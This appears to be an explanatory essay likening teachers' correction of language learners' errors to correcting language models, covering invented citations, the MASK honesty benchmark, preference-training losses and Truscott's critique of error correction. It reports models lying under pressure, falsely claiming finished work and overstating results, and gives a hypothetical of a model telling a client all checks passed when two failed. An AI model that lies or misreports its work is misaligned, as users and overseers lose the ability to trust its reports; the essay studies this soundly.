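# Does correcting a language model's specific errors teach general honesty?

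## Corrections in the classroom and in model training

Written corrective feedback is a teacher's marking of language errors in a learner's text. Second-language teachers spend many hours on it, and researchers have argued over its value since 1996, when John Truscott called on teachers to abandon it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar question. People can mark false or misleading passages in a model's answers, and a developer can then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the corrections. The model may become more honest in general, or it may stop making only the errors that people marked.

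### Three ways to correct

A learner of English writes, "Last summer I visit my aunt in Lyon." The verb should be "visited".

A user asks a language model whether a short nap helps memory. The model says it does and cites a 2016 article in the *Journal of Sleep and Memory* in which Hallam and Reyes reported an 18 per cent gain in recall. Neither the article nor the journal exists. The false reference forms a span, which is a marked stretch of words within a model's answer.

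A teacher, or an annotator whose job is to mark model answers, can correct these two texts in the same three ways.

| Type of correction | The learner's sentence | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: supplies the right form | The teacher crosses out "visit" and writes "visited" above it. | The annotator replaces the span with "I cannot name a study that I am sure of." |
| Indirect: marks the place and leaves the repair to the writer | The teacher underlines "visit". | The annotator highlights the span and asks for a revision. |
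| Explained: states the rule or reason | The teacher writes, "Use the past simple for a finished action at a stated time in the past." | The annotator writes, "Give a reference only when you can identify the source. Otherwise say that you have none." |

*A typology of written corrective feedback types* (Ellis, 2009) is the source of this scheme, and it illustrates each type of correction on the same learner's story. Language researchers call explained correction "metalinguistic". Ellis's examples use either codes, such as "art." over a missing article, or numbered notes under the text that give the rule. For indirect correction, a teacher can underline the faulty word, or give less help by putting a cross in the margin and letting the student search the line for the error. For a model, the equivalent of a marginal cross would be a note that a paragraph contains a false claim somewhere.

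Researchers classify types of correction differently. In *Written Corrective Feedback*, a review of fifteen studies published after Truscott's article, Meng counts error codes as indirect correction, while Ellis counts them as metalinguistic. Two experiments on "indirect" feedback may therefore have given students different amounts of help. TESL Ontario, an association of English teachers, avoids the problem by placing the types on a continuum, from a count of errors in the margin to the correct form with an explanation.

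Direct correction also gives a learner more information than indirect correction. According to Chingchit (2024) in *Written Corrective Feedback under SLA Lens*, direct correction provides both positive evidence (the correct form) and negative evidence (that the original was wrong), while indirect correction provides only negative evidence. The difference hardly matters for a verb if the student knows the past tense, but it matters more for the citation, because highlighting a reference doesn't show whether the year, the journal or the whole article is wrong.

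Even direct correction of the citation is ambiguous, unlike correction of "visit". The annotator could have replaced Hallam and Reyes with a real article on naps, which would have supplied a fact. The rewrite in the table instead shows how to behave when the fact is missing. A model might learn either one without the other.

Focused feedback on a text corrects one or a few types of error, such as verb tense, and leaves the rest alone. Comprehensive feedback, which Ellis calls unfocused, corrects all errors. Students tend to want comprehensive feedback. In a 1991 survey of 100 college students that Meng cites, the majority asked for every error to be corrected. Ellis saw a case for focused feedback, since a student who sees many corrections of one error has richer evidence for working out the rule, but he allowed that comprehensive feedback might do better in the long run because it addresses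 more errors.

An annotator giving a model focused feedback might mark only one kind of dishonest behaviour, or failure type, such as invented citations. Comprehensive feedback would also mark overstated results and false claims that work is finished. Focused feedback is useful in research because it leaves some failure types uncorrected, and researchers can test whether honesty has spread to them.

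### Honesty and accuracy

Whether the invented citation is dishonest depends on what the model believed. Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Accuracy, in a model, means having correct beliefs. (In a learner's writing, it means using correct forms.) Many supposed tests of honesty consist of factual questions, so a model that knows more will look more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, or standard set of test items, meant to measure honesty and accuracy separately. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.

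Each item begins with a proposition whose truth the testers know, such as that the US poverty rate was 11.4 per cent in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for a text that a false figure would improve. Belief prompts ask about the same fact neutrally. The testers ask the neutral question three times and, where the answer is yes or no, add two related questions to see whether the replies are consistent. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives the example of asking whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's "belief", meaning an answer that stays consistent when nothing in the prompt pushes against it. They do not claim that a model believes things as a person does.

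A second language model then converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. *S* is the statement made under pressure, *B* is the belief, and *T* is the truth.

- If *S* differs from *B*, the model has lied.
- If *S* equals *B*, the model has been honest, even when *B* is false.
- If *B* differs from *T*, the model is inaccurate, whatever it said under pressure.
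- If the model dodges the question under pressure, or shows no stable belief, the testers record neither a lie nor an honest answer.

The formal definition of a lie also requires that the speaker intend the listener to accept *S* as true. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and inferred the intention from the setting rather than testing for it in each reply. They also left out lies of omission, so a model that hides a failed test by not mentioning it would not be counted as lying.

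Two checks suggest that the procedure detects real dishonesty. On a sample of 150 examples, scoring with human labels gave the same result as automatic scoring 86.4 per cent of the time. After OpenAI's GPT-4o had replied, the researchers also asked it to step out of the role set by the prompt and say whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases.

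Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The link between more computation and lower honesty has since weakened. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, reports that most of the newer models tested still fit the pattern, but two were far more honest than it predicts. The clearest evidence that honesty and accuracy can differ comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the safety documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That model and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 95.4 per cent for honesty on MASK, but on a test of factual recall, Mythos Preview answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly and Haiku 4.5 answered 6.5 per cent.

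High honesty scores can mislead, though. The usual score is one minus the proportion of lies, so it counts evasions as honest, along with answers to questions on which the model has no settled belief. Scale Labs puts those cases at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses. The best scores on the leaderboard are now about 96, and a model could raise its score by becoming vaguer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, also gives a normalised score, which counts only the cases where testers could identify what the model knew.

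The same method can be used to classify the citation. Suppose someone repeatedly asks the model, in fresh conversations with nothing at stake, whether Hallam and Reyes published an article on naps in 2016. If it answers no every time, its original answer contradicted its belief. If it answers yes every time, its original answer was honest but inaccurate. If its answers vary, it had no belief and produced a plausible reference anyway. MASK would not record that last case as a lie, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* likewise lists wrong citations under factual hallucinations, apart from the MASK results. But a model that states a guess as a fact is not saying what it believes either. *Honesty & Hallucinations* also counts calibration, which means expressing doubt when confidence is low, as part of honesty. The invented citation does not meet that broader standard if the model was guessing.

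### Errors and mistakes

Language teaching has had a related distinction for much longer. In *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, Corder (1967) separated errors from mistakes. A learner makes an error because she does not know the correct form. TeachingEnglish, a website for language teachers, gives the example "I buyed a new book", from a learner who does not know that "buy" has an irregular past. The wrong word is good evidence of the rule she is following. A mistake is a slip by someone who knows the form, caused by tiredness, a lapse of memory or strong emotion. People usually notice their own mistakes at once and can correct them.

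Corder thought that mistakes had no significance for learning, while a teacher could tell from errors how far the learner had come. He admitted that the two were hard to tell apart. A teacher who has only the sentence "Last summer I visit my aunt" cannot know which it contains.

In Corder's terms, a lie resembles a mistake, because the speaker has the right information but says something else, while a falsehood told in ignorance resembles an error. GPT-4o's admissions after the testers removed the pressure look something like a fluent speaker quickly correcting a slip. But lies and mistakes have different causes. Corder's mistakes are accidents with no pattern, whereas a model that lies under pressure is responding to something in the prompt, and a similar prompt may well produce another lie.

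The distinction affects what a correction has to achieve. A learner who does not know "bought" needs somebody to supply it, and Ellis recommends direct correction for students who cannot repair an error themselves. Similarly, correcting a model's false belief that the Hallam and Reyes article exists improves its accuracy without changing its honesty. If the model already answers correctly when asked neutrally, more information will not help, and training has to change what the model does with the information it has.

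Comparing students with models is an analogy. A student who reads a correction may understand it, forget it or resent it, while fine-tuning adjusts a model's numerical weights to make some outputs more likely. Classroom experiments can suggest hypotheses about models, but only experiments on models can test them.

### Four steps of transfer

Transfer is improvement on cases that nobody corrected. To measure it, a researcher needs to test the model on the corrected case as a baseline, then on cases that differ from it more and more. If a developer fine-tuned a model only on corrections of invented citations, for example, the baseline would test whether the model still invents citations.

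| Step | Test | What an improved model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The same item | A user asks again whether naps help memory. | It no longer cites Hallam and Reyes. |
| 2. A new item of the same failure type | A user asks whether coffee shortens reaction times. | It invents no reference. |
| 3. A different failure type | A user asks for ten checks on a program, and the model completes six. | It reports six. |
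| 4. A different failure type, under pressure to lie | Two checks fail, and the model's instructions tell it to assure a client that all ten passed. | It does not say that they passed. |

A narrow fix stops at step 2. General honesty reaches steps 3 and 4.

Success on the same item shows very little. Corder, following work on how children learn their first language, pointed out that a child who says something correctly may only be repeating what he has heard. Likewise, a model that drops one reference may have learned only to avoid one string of words. A good result on the coffee question rules that out, but the model may still have learned only a narrow rule such as "be careful with references", which would not improve the report on the program.

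The test under pressure needs to be a separate step because a model can report its work truthfully in ordinary conditions and still give in under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 less often falsely claimed to have completed tasks than earlier models did. But it was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. The comparison shows that truthful reporting can improve while honesty under pressure gets worse, but it wasn't designed to study corrections, and the models differ in many ways.

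Pressure also makes results harder to interpret. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take one of the MASK scenarios and ask whether a model that follows its instructions is trying to deceive anyone or is playing a part written by the prompt. They add that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, in which case a statement that looks like a lie is sincere. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious role-play and prompts that cite new evidence, but Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet label such cases with confidence. Giving a model the same prompts before and after the corrections removes part of the difficulty, but the corrections might have taught the model to decline roles, which would raise its score without making it more honest.

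The first three steps have counterparts in the classroom. A student can revise the sentence about Lyon, use the past tense correctly in a new text written after the feedback, or improve on a point of grammar that the teacher never marked. The fourth, the pressure test, has no counterpart, because nobody gives a student a reason to write "visit" while knowing that "visited" is right. Meng reports that Truscott accepted only greater accuracy in new texts as evidence of learning and dismissed successful revision as irrelevant. Many of the better-controlled studies that followed met his standard. Most of these tested the second step by correcting just two uses of the English article, "a" for a first mention and "the" for later ones, and then measuring those same two uses in new texts.

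## How a marked span changes a model's weights

Suppose the annotator has replaced the false reference in the nap answer, and the developer wants to train on the change. The original answer, shortened, reads, "A short nap improves recall. Hallam and Reyes (2016) found a gain of 18 per cent. Twenty minutes is enough." The corrected answer reads, "A short nap improves recall. I cannot name a study that I am sure of. Twenty minutes is enough."

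A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. To train the model, a developer chooses a loss, a number that falls as these probabilities get closer to what the developer wants. A program calculates how changing each weight would change the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The annotator's highlight therefore affects the model only by determining which tokens enter the loss and whether they should become more or less likely.

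### Training on the corrected words

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the corrected answer, which makes its tokens more likely. *HyperEdit* (2025), which describes a way to train models to edit text, includes a loss that counts only the changed tokens. Adapted to the nap answer, it is

$$L_{\text{edit}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the corrected answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's earlier tokens. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for a changed token and 0 for a copied one. A program sets the mask by finding the longest sequence of tokens that the original and corrected answers share in the same order, then marking the rest of the corrected answer as changed.

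In the nap answer, the mask selects "I cannot name a study that I am sure of." For simplicity, treat that whole sentence as one token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.02, the loss is −log 0.02, or 3.91, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 0.08, the loss falls to 2.53. The formula doesn't include the sentence naming Hallam and Reyes, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one. A real reference would become less likely for the same reason.

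Without the mask, the copied words make up most of the loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a possible consequence of this in *HelpSteer3*. They had people write feedback on models' answers and other people edit the answers accordingly. Using edits of 14,461 answers, they then fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights to produce the edited version from the prompt, the original answer and the feedback. The fine-tuned model returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults, although the human editors had never done so.

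Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learned to copy because copying gets most tokens right. Fine-tuning computes the loss token by token, and human editors keep most of the original, so if an editor changes 10 tokens out of 200, a model that simply copies gets 190 right. They offered this as a likely explanation but did not isolate it in an experiment. They stopped the plain copying by training a second model to score edits and using its scores in reinforcement learning. They trained the second model on pairs they had built, in which a good edit beat either an unchanged copy or an edit that ignored the feedback.

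A model that answers the nap question has no original in its input to copy. Even so, most of the terms in an unmasked loss would be for sentences that nobody corrected. *HyperEdit* adds the masked loss to the ordinary one, so that the changed words count for more.

### Training on the pair

The original answer is also useful, because it shows what the model should stop writing. Together the two answers form a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used loss for such pairs, known as DPO. For one pair it is

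$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The corrected answer is $y^+$ and the original is $y^-$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference between the two logarithms, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the corrected answer becomes more likely relative to the original.

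An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is a sum with one term per token. Before the first edit, the two answers are identical, so the model gives each token the same probability in both. Subtracting one answer's log probability from the other's cancels these terms, so they have no effect on the weights. After the edit, the same words can have different probabilities because the text before them differs. For example, "Twenty minutes is enough" follows an invented study in one answer and an admission of ignorance in the other. The model may therefore give its tokens different probabilities, in which case their terms don't cancel.

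The following example again treats each sentence as one token. It compares the frozen copy with the model after some training.

| Sentence | Probability in the corrected answer | Log ratio | Probability in the original answer | Log ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Changed sentence | 0.02 → 0.08 | 1.39 | 0.30 → 0.15 | −0.69 | 2.08 |
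| Ending | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.40 | −0.22 | 0.22 |

The differences add up to 2.30. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58. About a tenth of the gain comes from the ending, which nobody corrected. The model has become less likely to generate the advice that twenty minutes is enough after citing Hallam and Reyes, although that advice was not wrong. *GAW-PO* (2026) also criticizes DPO for penalizing correctly copied text in a rejected answer as much as the error.

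In practice the leftover part may be small. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model make minimal corrections to a smaller model's failed solutions, then trained the smaller model on the pairs. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the changed tokens accounted for 94 to 95 per cent of the gap in log-probability between the corrected and original solutions, and identical tokens after an edit made up the rest.

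Deshmukh and colleagues therefore use a version of DPO that sums only over the changed tokens. A developer can also give the other tokens less weight without removing them. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), which targets invented references to earlier examinations, multiplies the log-probabilities of irrelevant tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 removes them from the loss, and a factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO. Marking spans may not always be necessary, though. In an example from *From r to Q* (2024), DPO training on whole answers changed a model's probabilities most on the tokens that stated two false details, a salary and a job title.

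DPO has another weakness that matters for small corrections. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. In the example, suppose the probability of the admission drops from 0.02 to 0.01 and that of the Hallam and Reyes sentence drops from 0.30 to 0.03. The loss is lower because the admission has become more likely relative to the other sentence, but a probability of 0.28 has moved to other continuations, and one of those could be a different invented study.

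Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that such shifts happen and can be severe. Training a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a single prompt lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The most damaging pairs were those whose two replies the model represented internally in similar ways. Shared wording alone did not identify these pairs, so a light edit is not necessarily dangerous, but an original and its minimal correction are obvious candidates for this kind of damage.

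One remedy is to add a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of good answers. In experiments by Deshmukh and colleagues, DPO on the changed tokens alone did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, but it did better when both included a term for the model's own correct solutions. Small corrections also worked better than large ones. After training on minimal edits, the model solved 56 per cent of problems it had always failed, and 92 per cent of a separate set of ordinary problems. Training on reference solutions written without regard to its attempts gave 49 and 74 per cent. Two sets of heavier rewrites gave 30 and 25 per cent on the hard problems. A local correction can therefore teach a skill while changing little else. These experiments don't show whether it can teach honesty, because the tasks were mathematics, code, science and the use of software tools.

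### Marked spans in practice

The experiment closest to the nap example is in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them from the documents. Four annotators highlighted the spans they liked and disliked, and chose reasons from a list. They also chose which answer in each pair they preferred overall.

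The final data covered 277 answers, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones. The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they almost never marked exactly the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues did not count these differences as contradictions, because annotators did not have to mark every fault. Highlighting spans and giving reasons added little work. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for the A/B choice alone.

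Llama then rewrote its own answers, which kept the corrections close to on-policy. It repaired one disliked span at a time, from left to right, using the annotator's reasons. Each repair produced a new version of the whole answer, so an answer with five disliked spans had six versions. The researchers paired each version with the next and marked the later one as better. In terms of written corrective feedback, the annotators gave explained correction and the model made the revision. The reasons guided the rewriting but were not part of the training pairs, so the experiment did not test training with reasons.

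They compared several ways of using the data. Human judges made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automated judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The scores below are Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

| Training data | Pairs | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
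| Final rewrites, fine-tuning only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first repair | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Based on the human ratings, the model trained on all the adjacent versions would beat the one trained on A/B choices about 73 per cent of the time. Its lead over the model trained on full rewrites was only 22 points, well within the margin of error. Revising answers according to marked spans clearly helped, but splitting the revision into single steps added little that the experiment could detect. Fine-tuning on the final rewrites alone did nothing, because the models needed the contrast between better and worse versions.

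For each kind of data, the researchers tried four losses and kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts. Ordinary DPO did best on the A/B choices, and APO-down, a variant designed for closely matched pairs, did best on every kind of revision. Training with ordinary DPO on adjacent versions sometimes made the model degenerate catastrophically, as one would expect from the work of Razin and colleagues.

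CH-Wang and colleagues did not test honesty or unseen failure types. Their list of reasons for disliking a span includes false statements, wrong attributions and misrepresented sources, so some of the corrections concerned the kind of error in the nap answer. But the judges only said which answer they preferred overall. The improvement extended to new prompts outside the training set, but the researchers did not measure whether the model invented fewer sources or reported its own work more truthfully.

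### Changing a single fact

Knowledge editing is a narrower correction than rewriting a span. Researchers change one fact that a model has stored, then test whether its other answers change to match. An example would be removing the belief that Hallam and Reyes wrote their article. Such edits concern accuracy rather than honesty, but they are a useful limiting case because, for a single fact, it is clear in advance which other answers should change.

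*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains how the RippleEdits benchmark tests this. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it names a new sibling for the musician Prince. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should then give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when the question refers to Prince by his full name or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about his mother should stay the same.

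RippleEdits and MQuAKE, a similar benchmark from 2023, showed that models edited with early methods could often repeat a new fact without drawing its consequences. ROME, one of the best-known of these methods, writes the fact into a single layer, and later work found that a model can reach that layer too late to use the fact in a longer chain of reasoning. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) spread the same fact across several layers, which nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 percentage points.

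The problem persists in recent models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But they were right only about 30 per cent of the time on questions that required a second step, such as naming the head of state of that person's country. Weakness at two-step questions explains only part of this, since the models had answered 51 to 54 per cent of the same kinds of question correctly with their original facts. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps.

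Shi traced the failure to the middle layers, where a model begins to use its representation of "her country" to look up the head of state. Fine-tuning had made "Japan" a likely output, but in one of the models the representation of "her country" was still closer to the old country in most cases. Shi then added a loss term that pulls this representation towards the one the model forms when it reads the word "Japan". Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62 and 71 per cent.

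A better loss function can make a correction spread further, at least when researchers know which internal representation the correction's implications depend on. For a fact about citizenship, they can get the target representation by having the model read a sentence about Japan. The target for a disposition such as not inventing things is much less clear.

Ordinary fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of unrelated facts. Shi asked the edited models about other subjects of the same relation, such as other people's citizenship, using only questions that the models had answered correctly before. After the edits, they answered just 26 to 42 per cent correctly. Training on a narrow correction can therefore change a model's answers about unrelated facts while failing to change its answers about facts that follow from the correction.

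### Why the loss does not decide the question

Corrections can affect text outside the loss because the same weights produce every answer. In the worked example, the probability of the opening sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.55 even though its terms had cancelled. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO update on one pair also made answers close in meaning to the preferred one more likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. The nap correction might therefore lower the chance of an invented study about coffee. Whether a false report about a program counts as similar depends on how the model represents the two cases, which neither formula describes.

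Two models trained on several hundred corrected citations could learn different lessons. One might learn to admit that it has no source when a user asks about research, while the other might learn not to present anything it has made up as fact. Both could give a high probability to "I cannot name a study that I am sure of" and a low one to Hallam and Reyes, and do equally well on every other corrected answer. The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probabilities of the corrected tokens, and the DPO loss only on those of the two answers in each pair. If the models give the same probabilities, they have the same loss. Their behavior would differ if they had completed only six of ten checks and had to report on their work.

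More corrections of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, because both rules fit those too. Correcting false progress reports would distinguish them, but false reports would then no longer be an uncorrected type of failure. The rule a model learns depends on its starting weights, the choice of examples, and the training procedure, which may favour the broader rule.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) describes training that rewards only the true sentences in a preferred answer and penalises only the false ones in a rejected answer. In its experiments, factual accuracy improved even on subjects not used in training, and the variety of training topics mattered more than the number of questions.

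*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compares four kinds of invention in computer code by training a separate model on each, with the same number of examples and the same settings. The four kinds are made-up methods, parameters, variables and imports (the lines that load other software). Training on methods, parameters or variables gave nearly identical results on every test, as if each had taught the model not to invent names. The model trained only on imports did best on invented imports but failed almost entirely at completing several lines of code. All four kinds are invented names in code, so even the successful transfer stayed close to the errors in the training data.

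## The case that correction fixes only what was corrected

If two models can fit the same corrections and still behave differently elsewhere, a developer can't assume that training has taught anything beyond the corrections. Truscott reached a similar view of language learners while teaching writing in the 1990s. In an interview, *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues* (Mohebbi, 2021), he recalled that he had corrected his students' errors conscientiously but saw no meaningful benefit, and that his colleagues complained of students who repeated the same mistakes after several corrections.

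### The studies Truscott reviewed

Truscott (1996), in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, argued that writing courses should drop grammar correction altogether. He did not object to comments on content or organisation. He agreed that accuracy matters but claimed that correction does not produce it. He also thought correction did harm by taking up time and making students avoid difficult constructions.

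He began with research on native speakers, where two large reviews had found that correction had little or no effect on writing ability. He thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who believed that second-language learners were different. He then went through the second-language research, where the main studies were by Semke, Robb and colleagues, Kepner, and Sheppard.

| Study | What the groups received | Result |
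|---|---|---|
| Semke (1984), ten weeks, students of German | Comments on content; corrections; both; or marked errors to correct themselves | No significant difference in accuracy. The group with comments only wrote more fluently. |
| Robb and colleagues (1986), about nine months | The correct form; an error code; highlighting; or a count of errors in the margin | No significant difference |
| Kepner (1991), twelve weeks, students of Spanish | Corrections with short explanations, or comments on content | No significant difference in accuracy. The group with comments expressed more complex ideas. |
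| Sheppard (1992) | Coded errors and meetings about them, or comments and meetings about content | Both groups improved equally on verb forms. Only the group with comments improved at marking where sentences end. |

Robb and colleagues had no uncorrected group. Truscott proposed treating the students who received only a count of their errors as uncorrected, because another study had found that learners usually could not identify an error even when shown exactly where it was. This is a reasonable guess, but a count may still prompt students to check their work, in which case all four groups had some help. The other three studies compared correction with comments on content. They show what a teacher gains or loses by choosing one over the other, but they are weaker evidence of what correction does by itself.

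### Pseudolearning

Truscott also had reason to expect these results. Researchers had found that learners acquire certain grammatical structures in a fairly fixed order, in and out of the classroom, even when the syllabus follows a different order. Learners of English, for example, usually master the "-ing" of "visiting" long before the "-s" of "she visits". When a teacher corrects a missing "-s", the student may not yet be ready to learn it.

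Truscott allowed that bad timing alone might explain the failures, but he knew of no evidence that well-timed correction worked, and he thought nobody understood the sequences well enough to time it. This part of his case supports a weaker claim than his conclusion. If success depends on readiness, some corrections should work by luck, when they address a structure that the student is about to learn.

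Truscott's other reason was that correction could produce only explicit knowledge, a view he shared with the linguist Stephen Krashen. *Corrective Feedback in L2 Writing* (Van Beuningen, 2010) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which is conscious knowledge of rules that a learner can put into words, from implicit knowledge, which is unconscious and which a speaker can use quickly without thinking about grammar. Truscott called the result of correction "pseudolearning" and described it as "a superficial and possibly transient form of knowledge".

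After correction, the student who wrote "Last summer I visit my aunt" may be able to recite the rule, repair the sentence and pass a test on the past tense. If she then writes "Yesterday we cook together" to a friend while thinking about her news, she has pseudolearned the past tense. Many researchers reject the sharp division between explicit knowledge and fluent use, and think that practice can turn the first into the second.

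Researchers who are more sympathetic to correction have also found something like pseudolearning in their experiments. In *The comparative effect of direct written corrective feedback and metalinguistic explanation*, Shintani and Ellis studied how 39 learners in the United States used "a" and "an". Direct correction had no effect on their accuracy. A handout explaining the rule improved their scores on an error-correction test and in a new text written straight away, but the gain was gone in another new text two weeks later. The experiment shows that explicit knowledge can fade quickly, but the students saw the handout only once, and repeated explanation might have made the knowledge last.

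### New writing and a control group

Supporters of correction could already cite studies with positive results, but Truscott replied that these studies had tested something else. In one, students who received a teacher's comments produced better final drafts than students who did not, which shows only that help with a composition improves that composition. In another, by Lalande, students on a new programme of coded corrections and rewriting did better than a comparison group that had also received corrections. Truscott remarked that this result could equally mean the new programme was less harmful than the corrections the comparison group received.

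A gain therefore had to appear in new writing and be larger than the gain of students who had received no correction. An experiment in Taiwan shows why the control group matters. Frear, in *The Effect of Focused and Unfocused Direct Written Corrective Feedback*, had 91 students retell a story, gave two of three groups direct corrections, and then had everyone retell a different story. He scored their use of the past tense out of 100.

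| Group | First story | Second story | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections of the past tense only | 38.9 | 63.4 | 24.4 |
| Corrections of all errors | 29.9 | 60.3 | 30.4 |
| No corrections | 27.3 | 44.7 | 17.4 |

The control group improved by 17 points without any corrections, while the two corrected groups improved by 24 and 30. Without a control group, a teacher would credit the corrections with the full gains. Chance could plausibly account for the difference in improvement between the corrected groups and the control group (p = 0.13). Frear concluded that both kinds of correction had worked, because the corrected groups scored significantly higher than the control group, but that test combined scores from both stories, and the corrected groups had started higher.

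Truscott and Angela Hsu (2008) set out to show that success in revision is not evidence of learning. Two groups of students learning English as a foreign language each wrote a narrative and then revised it. The researchers marked the errors for one group, while the other revised without help. All the students then wrote a new narrative without help, and the researchers compared error rates. According to Van Beuningen, the marks made the revisions more accurate but not the new narratives.

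Karim and Nassaji (2018) found the same pattern in a later experiment with 53 intermediate learners. The corrected groups revised better than the control group but did not write significantly better new texts.

The 2008 result may, however, reflect a ceiling effect. Bruton (2009) criticised the study's design in *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing*, and Van Beuningen cites him for the possibility that the students' first narratives contained so few errors that correction had little room to improve the next ones. The result still undermines revision as a measure of learning, but it is much weaker evidence that marking errors teaches nothing.

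### Truscott's meta-analysis

In 2007 Truscott combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. He measured effect size with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Researchers usually treat a *d* below 0.2 as negligible.

In *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, Truscott found an average effect of −0.155 across five studies that compared students with and without correction, a very small difference in favour of no correction. Two other ways of averaging gave −0.204 and −0.247. Across seven studies that measured only how much corrected students improved, the average gain was 0.148. He concluded that correction was ineffective and possibly harmful.

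Another meta-analysis, by Russell and Spada in 2006, found an effect of 1.16, a large benefit. Much of the gap comes from the choice of studies. Russell and Spada included three that measured only editing or revision, with effects of 1.98, 1.25 and 2.18. Truscott counted only studies that tested "practical use", in which learners write to express ideas or feelings. This excluded gap-filling, translation of example sentences and any other test that draws attention to the form being taught. Truscott also found that Russell and Spada had reversed the sign of one result, entering −0.74 as 0.74.

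Truscott sets a stricter standard than most of his opponents. As Shintani and Ellis explain, he was asking whether correction builds "genuine knowledge of language", meaning implicit knowledge. Ferris, who defended correction in 1999, was asking whether it helps students write more accurately. A student writing an essay or a job application has time to stop and remember a rule. If she writes "visited" but would still say "visit" in conversation, her writing is more accurate even though she lacks implicit knowledge of the rule, so Truscott and Ferris could both be right about her.

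Truscott's standard also leaves only five studies. Their average could easily miss a modest benefit, and someone with different views might have chosen different studies. Truscott calls himself biased, says he wrote the paper to show that correction does not work, and thinks all reviewers should declare their beliefs.

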